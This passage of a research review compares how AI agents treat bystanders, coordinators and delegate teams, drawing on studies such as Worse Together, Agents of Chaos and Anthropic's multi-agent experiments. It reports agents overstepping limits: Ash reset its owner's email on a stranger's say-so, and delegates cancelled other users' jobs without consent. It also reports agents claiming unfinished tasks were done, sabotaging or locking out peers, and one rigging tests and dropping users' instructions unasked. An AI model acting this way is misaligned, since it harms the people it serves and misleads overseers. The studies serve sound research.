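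The percentages include any loss of empowerment, however small. An assistant as likely to help the bystander as to hinder them would therefore score about 50%, so the rates from 43% to 61% are less alarming than they first appear, though this can't explain the 96% rate. The program that generated the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap them, so the rates don't show how often an assistant would disempower a bystander in an ordinary office.

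The study is also limited because its simulated people follow fixed route-planning programs and never adapt to the assistant. A real colleague who kept losing the meeting room might book earlier or complain to the manager. This could reduce the harm or start a race to book rooms that left everyone worse off.

### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly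 less.

This supports the defenders of loyalty on one point, since a user may be worse off when their agent also considers other people. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and accept that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. A smaller weight for the bystander might have reduced the user's loss, but they don't report testing one.

Some of the harm may have been avoidable without any loss to the user. Yang and colleagues say that their assistants chose actions that hurt the bystander even when reversible or mutually beneficial ones were available. Designers could therefore start with a tie-breaking rule, under which the agent does whatever is best for its user and, if several actions are equally good for the user, picks the one that harms others least. Even somebody who believes in strict loyalty could accept this, because the user loses nothing. The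 rule wouldn't help Dee, though, since the plan that harms her is much better for the three users than any other.

### Other ways to protect people whose goals are unknown

Researchers have also proposed penalties for side effects, which are changes that an agent's task doesn't require. Yang and colleagues discuss two. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. For example, it would penalise a robot that smashes a vase on its way to the printer, because no later action can bring back a state in which the vase is intact. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a list of other goals. It would also penalise the robot if one of those goals needed the vase.

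These penalties don't require knowledge of what Dee wants, but Yang and colleagues point out that such work usually deals with objects rather than people who act for themselves. The second penalty protects Dee only if the robot's abilities resemble hers. If the robot can drive over a cable that Dee would trip on, leaving the cable in the corridor does not reduce the robot's own options.

Other objectives directly protect what people can do. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an agent increases the number of choices open to somebody else. This is simpler to calculate than empowerment because it depends only on the states a person can reach, not on their actions. A designer could also list tasks bystanders might have, such as printing or leaving the building, and reward the agent for keeping those tasks possible.

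The table shows roughly how the work grows with the number of bystanders. The estimates are based on a grid of 25 squares, 5 possible moves, 1,000 simulations for each first move, 20 extra goals and 5 possible tasks per person.

| Method | What the agent has to calculate | One bystander | Ten bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Pairs of possible arrangements of the bystanders | 625 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
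| Attainable utility preservation | Its own prospects for each extra goal | 20 | 20 |
| Empowerment | Short simulations at each moment | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Preserving tasks, one person at a time | Possible tasks | 5 | 50 |
| Preserving tasks, everyone together | Combinations of tasks | 5 | 9.8 million |

An agent can avoid the enormous number in the first row by leaving people's positions out of the state, but then it can't detect that it has trapped someone. Attainable utility preservation needs the same number of calculations however many people there are, though each one gets harder as more people move around. Each empowerment simulation also has to move everybody, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation if the agent considers whole sequences of moves. Yang and colleagues add that a joint objective requires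 the agent to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic for a crowd of strangers.

Considering people one at a time can miss how they affect each other, as it can when inferring goals. Suppose an assistant books every meeting room except one. Checking ten colleagues separately would show that each can still book the last room, even though only one of them can use it.

In Dee's case, the noise makes her worse off without changing where she can go or what she can do, so her empowerment (her influence over the future) stays the same when two jobs run. An agent that protected only her empowerment would let her lose the full 7. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, making its user wait to keep open a door that no bystander ever wants to use. Measures that need no information about people's goals are useful for preventing obstruction, but agents still need to find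 out what bothers people.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI has taken a position on some of this in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which seems to cover Dee.

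The rules on instructions are stricter. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old and finds the chain of command, which puts OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users', fundamentally unchanged. In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless somebody higher in the chain grants it. If Ben emailed Ana's agent asking it to give up her booking, the agent would therefore consider the email as information but have no duty to obey it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar case from the new version, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask its user before paying one with changed bank details.

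In the 2025 version, OpenAI also told models to consider what third parties would plausibly prefer when interpreting instructions, and to favour approaches that cause little disruption to users or anyone else. But it barred them from acting as enforcers of morality or trying to benefit humanity directly without instructions.

The rule about disruption was in a section that users couldn't override, on side effects. OpenAI's 2026 revision made controlling side effects a user-level principle, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Firmer limits still apply to serious harms. For milder harms like Dee's, the change lets the user decide, even though the user gains from ignoring her.

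Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained this way presumably relies more on its own judgement about how much a stranger's inconvenience matters. That may help in situations the rules don't cover, but it makes the model's choices harder for a user to predict.

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

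### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied how agents dealt with people other than their owners. Each agent's owner had set it up and controlled its permissions. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server, long-term memory and virtual machines on which they could run commands. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

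In the first case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed. The non-owner asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The non-owner approved this twice. Nobody asked the owner before Ash reset the account and lost access to the owner's mail set-up.

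Across eleven case studies, Shapira and colleagues found agents that followed non-owners' instructions without authorisation, disclosed sensitive information and were deceived by people using false identities. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to each other. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures can happen, but didn't try to estimate how often they do. The study's conditions also made failure more likely, because the researchers gave the agents unusually broad powers and let untrusted people talk to them directly, which the software's security advice warns against.

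The simulated assistant in Disempower-Grid ignored a bystander completely, while Ash had the opposite failure and did so much for a non-owner that it harmed its owner. An agent can avoid both failures by giving weight to what happens to other people without taking orders from them.

That distinction is harder to keep in practice, because an agent often learns about people's interests from what they tell it. If Dee writes that the noise gives her migraines, her message is both evidence of harm and a request to stop. Someone who doesn't get migraines but wants the computer could send the same message. The more an agent cares about bystanders, the more a false complaint can achieve, and a bystander who lies may be harder to hold to account than a user. This seems to me the best argument for keeping agents loyal.

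### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual, and an experiment with real people could test that part. Researchers could give some people in a shared office strictly loyal agents, others agents that break ties in favour of bystanders, and others agents that give bystanders' interests some weight. Over several months, they would measure what users gained and what everyone else lost, including losses that empowerment doesn't capture, such as noise. Bystanders would need to be free to adapt, complain or get agents of their own. The researchers should also have some participants make false complaints, to test how easily people can exploit agents that consider bystanders.

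The case for strict loyalty would be much stronger if bystanders who could object in ordinary ways lost very little. An agent that ignored bystanders would be hard to defend if they still lost out as the simulated bystanders did, while users lost little by having considerate agents and those agents resisted false complaints. The results could also differ between places, since colleagues can complain to each other more easily than strangers in a station can.

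Even with complete results, someone with authority over Dee and the three users would still have to decide how much weight Dee should get, or all four would have to agree on a rule before anyone knew whose job would run.

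## Whether one coordinator or many delegates serves people better

Once people have agreed how much Dee's interests count, agents have to carry out the agreement. A single coordinator could do this for everyone, or each person's delegate could do its part. *Worse Together* comes closest to a direct test of the two arrangements. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and ran them with up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8 Max from Alibaba.

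Each scenario compares a coordinator with two kinds of delegate team, a silent team whose members can't send each other messages and a communicating team whose members can.

### Four environments

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for a decision about a product launch, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. The agents have to work out the priorities from remarks like these.

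All the jobs start automatically. If nobody stops any of them, the budget runs out when they are about a third done and almost nothing has finished. Splitting the shared computer's time equally between Ana, Ben and Chi fails for the same reason. Each job's value reflects the priorities the users described, and the score is the total value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

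In the merge queue, four users each want a bug fix in a software release. Every fix must pass automatic tests on one or two shared machines, which don't have time to test all four. In the hardest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes of testing and the release closes in 105. The score is the total value of the fixes that get into the release, again as a percentage of the best possible total.

The third environment is a fully booked clinic. Between 17 and 52 people phone during a morning, and some need an urgent appointment. An agent can fit them in only by moving someone else's routine appointment. It succeeds if the urgent patient gets a slot before the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. The score therefore depends partly on what happens to the displaced patient, whom the urgent patient's delegate does not represent.

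In the fourth, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book lodging together. Paliskara and colleagues point out that DoorDash, a delivery company, already lets several people's agents add to one cart. In each scenario, one user makes a request that affects the others. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the group not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free meals for him, because two plain side dishes will do. Following his request brings the order to $91.90, under the $92 limit. The score is the share of runs in which the final order or booking follows the request.

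The table gives average scores for the two Claude models, the only ones that Paliskara and colleagues tested in all four environments.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, communicating team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
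| Group orders | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did even worse with the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and they rarely honoured the request in group orders.

The values of the jobs are partly arbitrary, so Paliskara and colleagues recalculated the scores with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority. With the original values, the coordinator beat the communicating team in all 22 usable token-budget scenarios for Opus 5 and in 18 to 22 of 25 for the other models. The random values rarely changed these counts by more than two. Although the coordinators usually beat the teams, they were far from perfect at managing the budget, and Sonnet 5's achieved less than a third of the possible value.

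### Why the teams fell short

Under the token budget, many delegates never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of delegates that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two delegates per team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Scores tended to be lower when fewer delegates acted and when teams used more tokens on jobs that never finished. These are only correlations, and the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

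Some delegates overstepped by stopping or cutting back another user's jobs without consent. Those using the GPT and Qwen models did this about 4 to 7 times per run, those using Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and those using Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because meeting the budget requires stopping low-priority jobs. The group score therefore rewards takeovers even if the agent had no right to make them, though a user whose job disappeared overnight might still object.

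Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the benefits were spread, using Jain's index. The index equals 1 if everyone achieves the same share of what they wanted, and 0.25 if only one of four users achieves anything. On the shared computer, running Ben's and Chi's jobs and leaving Ana with nothing would score 0.67. Opus 5 spread benefits more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But an even spread isn't always desirable, because the most valuable plan may leave somebody out.

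In the merge queue, every agent had instructions to get the most valuable set of fixes into the release. The coordinators put 97% to 100% of pairs of fixes in the right order, while the teams of delegates did so for only 19% to 49%. A coordinator had all four users' explanations from the start, whereas a delegate had only its own user's and had to learn the rest from comments.

Each clinic scenario has two versions, which allows a closer look at the role of information. In one, a patient explains everything in a single call. For example, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, says that a dentist has given him an antibiotic, so he needs a blood test that day. In the other, the facts are scattered. Dennis asks only to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic an hour later, while asking a different delegate about her inhaler.

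| Model | One call, coordinator | One call, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For three of the five models, the team did nearly as well as the coordinator when each patient explained everything at once, but much worse when the facts were scattered. Opus 5's team did about equally badly in both versions. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, some delegate had all the facts by the end of the morning, but nobody booked the patient in time. Opus 5's delegates often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's delegates more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency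 department.

Messages didn't help much here. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases, and communicating teams succeeded in 69.5% of the same cases. The silent delegates could still read and write notes on patients' records, which seem to have been a good enough substitute for messages.

The clinic comparison may favour the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues chose scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. This selection can't easily explain the 36-percentage-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they didn't use to choose the scenarios.

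### Messages that arrived too late

In group orders, a message waits until the agent receiving it finishes its current turn, so an agent can fill the cart and place the order while a message about Darius's dinner is still waiting. The request had gone to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, depending on the model, but it was in that agent's context, the text the model can draw on, in only 47% to 67%.

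When the agent had the request in its context, the group honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. Late messages are therefore probably a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because even when the agent had the request, the group honoured it less often than the Claude coordinators did (88% and 75%).

Delegates also undid each other's work. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit made the order worse for the user whose request it affected, for example by removing a dish that user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 of these edits. In 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, delegates also stated a person's preference or health condition as fact when nothing they had read supported it.

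Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that the edits or the false claims caused the low scores. Claude models judged which claims were unsupported and which takeovers lacked consent, and nobody compared their judgements with human judgements. The rates for unsupported claims cover only communicating teams, so they don't show whether a coordinator would make fewer such claims.

### What the remedies achieved

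With the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it gave advice. Either way, the team's score rose by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't.

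The comparison isn't quite fair to the coordinator. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator had the instruction "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have improved too. Technical failures also removed many runs, including 121 of the 200 four-person runs with Sonnet 5 in the version where only the lead could change jobs and ranked them by value.

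A lead was less reliable in the merge queue. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Giving the delegates a priority order from the release manager helped more, but the best way to use that order depended on the model. The table shows averages over the three scenarios.

| What the team received | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
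|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 81% | 78% |
| The priority order | 96% | 83% |
| The order, and a rule that the last fix drops out | 81% | 98% |
| A lead and the order | 76% | 83% |
| A lead, the order, and a first message dropping the last fix | 97% | 97% |
| Coordinator, for comparison | 92% | 93% |

The rule that most helped Sonnet 5 cancelled the gain for Opus 5. Each version with a priority order had only four or five runs per scenario, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A priority order also settles the hardest question for the agents. If somebody had told the delegates on the shared computer to run Ben's job, then Chi's, then Ana's, they would have had little left to negotiate.

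In the clinic, adding three instructions was enough to raise the delegates' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The most important told delegates to check which routine appointments could move before sending an urgent patient away with advice or a later date. The others told them to act on what relatives said and to book the patient before ending the call. Coordinators reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but again without the new instructions.

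The clinic instructions were also closely tailored to the test. One told delegates that relatives' records were under the same family name, which an agent needs to know to get from Dennis's daughter to Dennis. The instructions show that delegates can do the job when somebody has already worked out why they fail, but a new clinic would first have to discover its own failures.

Paliskara and colleagues reran group-order scenarios that teams had failed. Because some reruns succeed by luck, they also reran the scenarios with no change, and teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference (47.4% and 29.4%). Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Adding notes to each item and requiring every delegate to approve its user's part raised them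 to 78.9% and 72.0%, though this further gain could be due to chance.

Written rules were less effective than the block. Paliskara and colleagues told delegates not to order until everyone had something in the cart, and not to change another person's items without permission. In new runs, success rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' rates. Delegates made more than 90% of their harmful changes to another person's items before that person's delegate had sent them any message.

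No remedy worked everywhere because the teams failed for different reasons. With the token budget, nobody set priorities, so a lead helped. In group orders, a lead could place the order before reading its messages just as easily as anyone else. In the clinic, delegates often had the facts but needed a firmer rule about acting on them. Designers therefore have to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy, and people whose agents meet by chance may have nobody to do this for them.

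Comparing the arrangements also takes a lot of compute and time. Paliskara and colleagues turned 74 of the scenarios, all except the merge queue, into a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with a communicating team of Opus 5 delegates takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. That is more than half of the 5.4 billion tokens needed to run every arrangement, which takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one at a time.

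### Teams with one shared goal

The delegates in these tests had to coordinate and handle conflicting requests. Experiments on teams with a single goal remove the conflict, so they help show how much of the difficulty comes from coordination alone.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they worked under a lead, discussed the task as equals, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of team changed the average score relative to the single agent's.

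| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well in financial analysis because the agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The agents' messages used up computation that the task needed.

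Having a lead check the work also limited the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures at 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for teams with a lead. The effect on results was smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may coordinate better.

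*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to expect that a single agent can often replace a team. It covers teams whose members all use the same model but have different roles, such as writer and reviewer. One agent can play each role in turn within one conversation. If it sees the same text at each step as the team member would have seen, it has the same probability of giving each answer. Since this holds at every step, the single agent is as likely as the team to produce any given conversation. The argument assumes that tools always return the same result for the same request, and that the choice of who acts next depends only on the text everyone can see.

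In tests with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks, the single agent scored between 3.7 points below and 1 point above the team. Xu and colleagues estimated that it cost the same or less on all six, because it didn't have to process the shared text again for each role.

This reasoning doesn't apply to delegates that keep secrets, because they don't all see the same text. But if Ana's, Ben's and Chi's delegates used the same model and shared all their information, a coordinator could imitate them exactly. Any advantage of separate delegates must therefore come from privacy, loyalty to one user, working at the same time or using different models.

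Other benchmarks also show that coordination is difficult even when agents' interests don't conflict. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents perform much worse than one agent with the same total workload. In *CoCoBench* (2026), simulated robots coordinated better when one planner received all their observations, and coordination became harder as teams grew from two robots to four. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents had coordination failures and sometimes sabotaged each other.

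Teams of newer models aren't clearly worth their extra cost either. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. These teams had a lead that divided up the work, so they should be easier to manage than delegates with separate users.

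### What the coordinator's lead depends on

The coordinators in *Worse Together* had two advantages. Each was the only agent, and it could see everybody's information. In the group order, the coordinator could read the health notes of all four colleagues, including Darius's diagnosis. People might not allow this, especially if their employer ran the coordinator. If Darius had kept his notes private, the coordinator might have bought him the expensive meal or something he couldn't eat. The scattered clinic cases suggest that access to information explains much of the coordinator's lead for some models, but the experiments don't fully separate the two advantages.

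The simulated users were also honest. Rosa volunteered that her job could wait until Friday, and Omar said his was routine. In a real laboratory, people who know that an agent ranks jobs by importance may stop admitting such things. Delegates don't remove the temptation to exaggerate, and a loyal delegate might exaggerate more skilfully than its user. These experiments can't show which arrangement exaggeration would harm more.

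Apart from the clinic, the groups had at most 16 users. Delegates might do worse in larger groups, given how participation fell, but coordinators in Muses-Bench also became worse at scheduling as groups grew towards 20 people.

The scores also measure what supporters of a coordinator care about. Most measure a group total, though the one for group orders measures whether a single user's request survived. Someone who wants a delegate may care more about privacy, or about having an agent that never trades away their interests. A coordinator could, for example, score 100% on the token budget by cancelling all of Rosa's work every night.

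For a team of colleagues with few secrets and a common employer, the results support starting with a coordinator, which did better with ordinary instructions and used fewer tokens. The case for delegates is stronger where people don't trust whoever would run the coordinator, or where someone can set clear rules for the shared resource. Blocking agents from placing orders before they read their messages, for example, doesn't require anyone to reveal their health records to a central agent. Adding a lead is more of a compromise, because a lead that ranks everyone's jobs by value takes over the choice of weights.

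A better experiment would vary the number of agents and their access to information separately. Some groups would have a coordinator and others would have delegates. Within each arrangement, some agents would see everything and others only what their users agreed to share. All the agents would get the same instructions, including any remedies. The users should be real people with something to gain, and they should be free to exaggerate or withhold facts. Groups would range from four users to perhaps a hundred. Researchers would record what each user and bystander gained or lost, what private information leaked and how many tokens the agents used.

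If a coordinator still did better when it saw only what people chose to share, it would be hard to justify using delegates for their performance. If delegates with pooled information and the same instructions did as well as the coordinator, the current gap would mostly be due to differences in the agents' information and instructions. People could then choose between the arrangements based on privacy, cost and control.

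## Whether well-behaved single agents make a well-behaved group

Better models might make remedies such as team leads and blocked orders unnecessary. An agent that behaves safely alone and understands what other agents are doing should behave at least as well in a group, where they can also catch its mistakes. If so, developers who keep improving single agents will get well-behaved groups without much extra work.

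The opposing view is that designers have to build and test good group behaviour separately. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group often lacks safety properties that all its members have. For example, a monitor that checks each agent separately can miss a harmful project that somebody has split into harmless-looking tasks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also treats a group's alignment as a separate question from that of its members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple systems could accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

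### Consultants and programmers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten of them, the agents wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these scenarios drew on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote a program, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

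With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals blind also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

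The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided up the work, and an agent responsible only for financial projections rarely considered whether the whole plan was ethical. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Colleagues also bypassed agents that refused to take part, so a refusal didn't stop the proposal as it would have if the agent had been working alone.

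Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below the single agents' scores.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The first two rows are good evidence for the optimistic view, because the newer model improved the teams much more than the single agents. In the news task, it made teams and single agents more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, so a team had little room to score worse.

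### When nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two programming tasks to five Claude models, most of them newer than Opus 4.5. In the sepsis task, the program had to decide whether to treat each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because that budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, half the number with sepsis.

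In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other.

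The results show that a more capable model can have a large gap even after an earlier model has nearly closed it. They don't show that the newer models are worse than Opus 4.5, because these teams were structured differently from those of Shen and colleagues, whose coders approved each other's work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because somebody else might act. A coder responsible for one part may never run the finished program on patient data. If it does and finds that the program misses cases, it may leave the problem for somebody else to fix.

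To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed harm and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. In the news task, however, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

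Making agents more willing to interfere isn't a complete answer. An agent that keeps to its assigned task is often doing what its designers want, and one that freely changes other agents' work can also cause harm, as the takeovers in *Worse Together* showed.

Reviews by extra agents, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably work either. A group chat helped two of the models, but only partly.

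The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought every model's team up to the range of the single agents in the sepsis task, and all but Opus 4.6's to within a few points in the news task. The safety lead alone gave uneven results. The specification alone didn't make teams test more, but it seems to have made their choices more cautious. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's score above the single agent's.

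All of this takes the single agent's choices as the standard. A program that treated all 100 patients would have a perfect safety score but cost four times the budget, so a lower score could reflect a different view of the trade-off between safety and cost. The transcripts are stronger evidence of a fault, because they show that many teams never checked what their program did to patients. The remedy also depends on a shared goal and a manager who can appoint a lead, and agents acting for different users may have neither.

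### Three agents with conflicting orders

In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic tested agents without a shared goal. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended: one agent won by force by locking the others out, all but one gave up (which Anthropic calls passivity), all three agreed to a truce, or they never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or without a settlement.

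This is a large improvement in ending conflicts, but not in avoiding them. Agents using Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the others out first, then restored their access and made peace. These episodes count as truces, although a user could have lost hours of work before the agents reached one. A more capable agent can also lock others out faster, so it may reconsider too late. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out a task doesn't by itself make a model better at coordinating.

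The truces weren't always good for users either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two dropped their users' instructions without asking the users. In many other episodes that ended peacefully, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. That seems better, because the people who gave the conflicting orders can then settle it.

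The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, which may have helped them predict each other. The experiment doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would make peace with another company's agent.

### Combining work and facts

In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. They had a message forum and a shared codebase to which each agent could propose changes. As groups grew, the share of proposals that made it into the game fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models made 876 and 980 proposals but completed few, often because the changes conflicted.

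Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their proposals, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. A high completion rate can therefore mean either that agents have learned to work together or that they have divided up the job and stopped interacting.

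Agents can also fail to combine what they know. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different fact in favour of the second. Each agent knows more facts in favour of the first candidate, but together they know three in favour of the first and four in favour of the second. If the facts matter equally, the group should choose the second candidate, but it will do so only if the agents share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

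Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind with each model. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the other models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

Telling agents to trust each other more wouldn't be a safe fix. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent has to believe a colleague who is the only one to know an important fact, but doubt one whose reports contradict everyone else's. Anthropic points out that people have reputations, courts and markets to help with this, and that agents have no equivalent yet.
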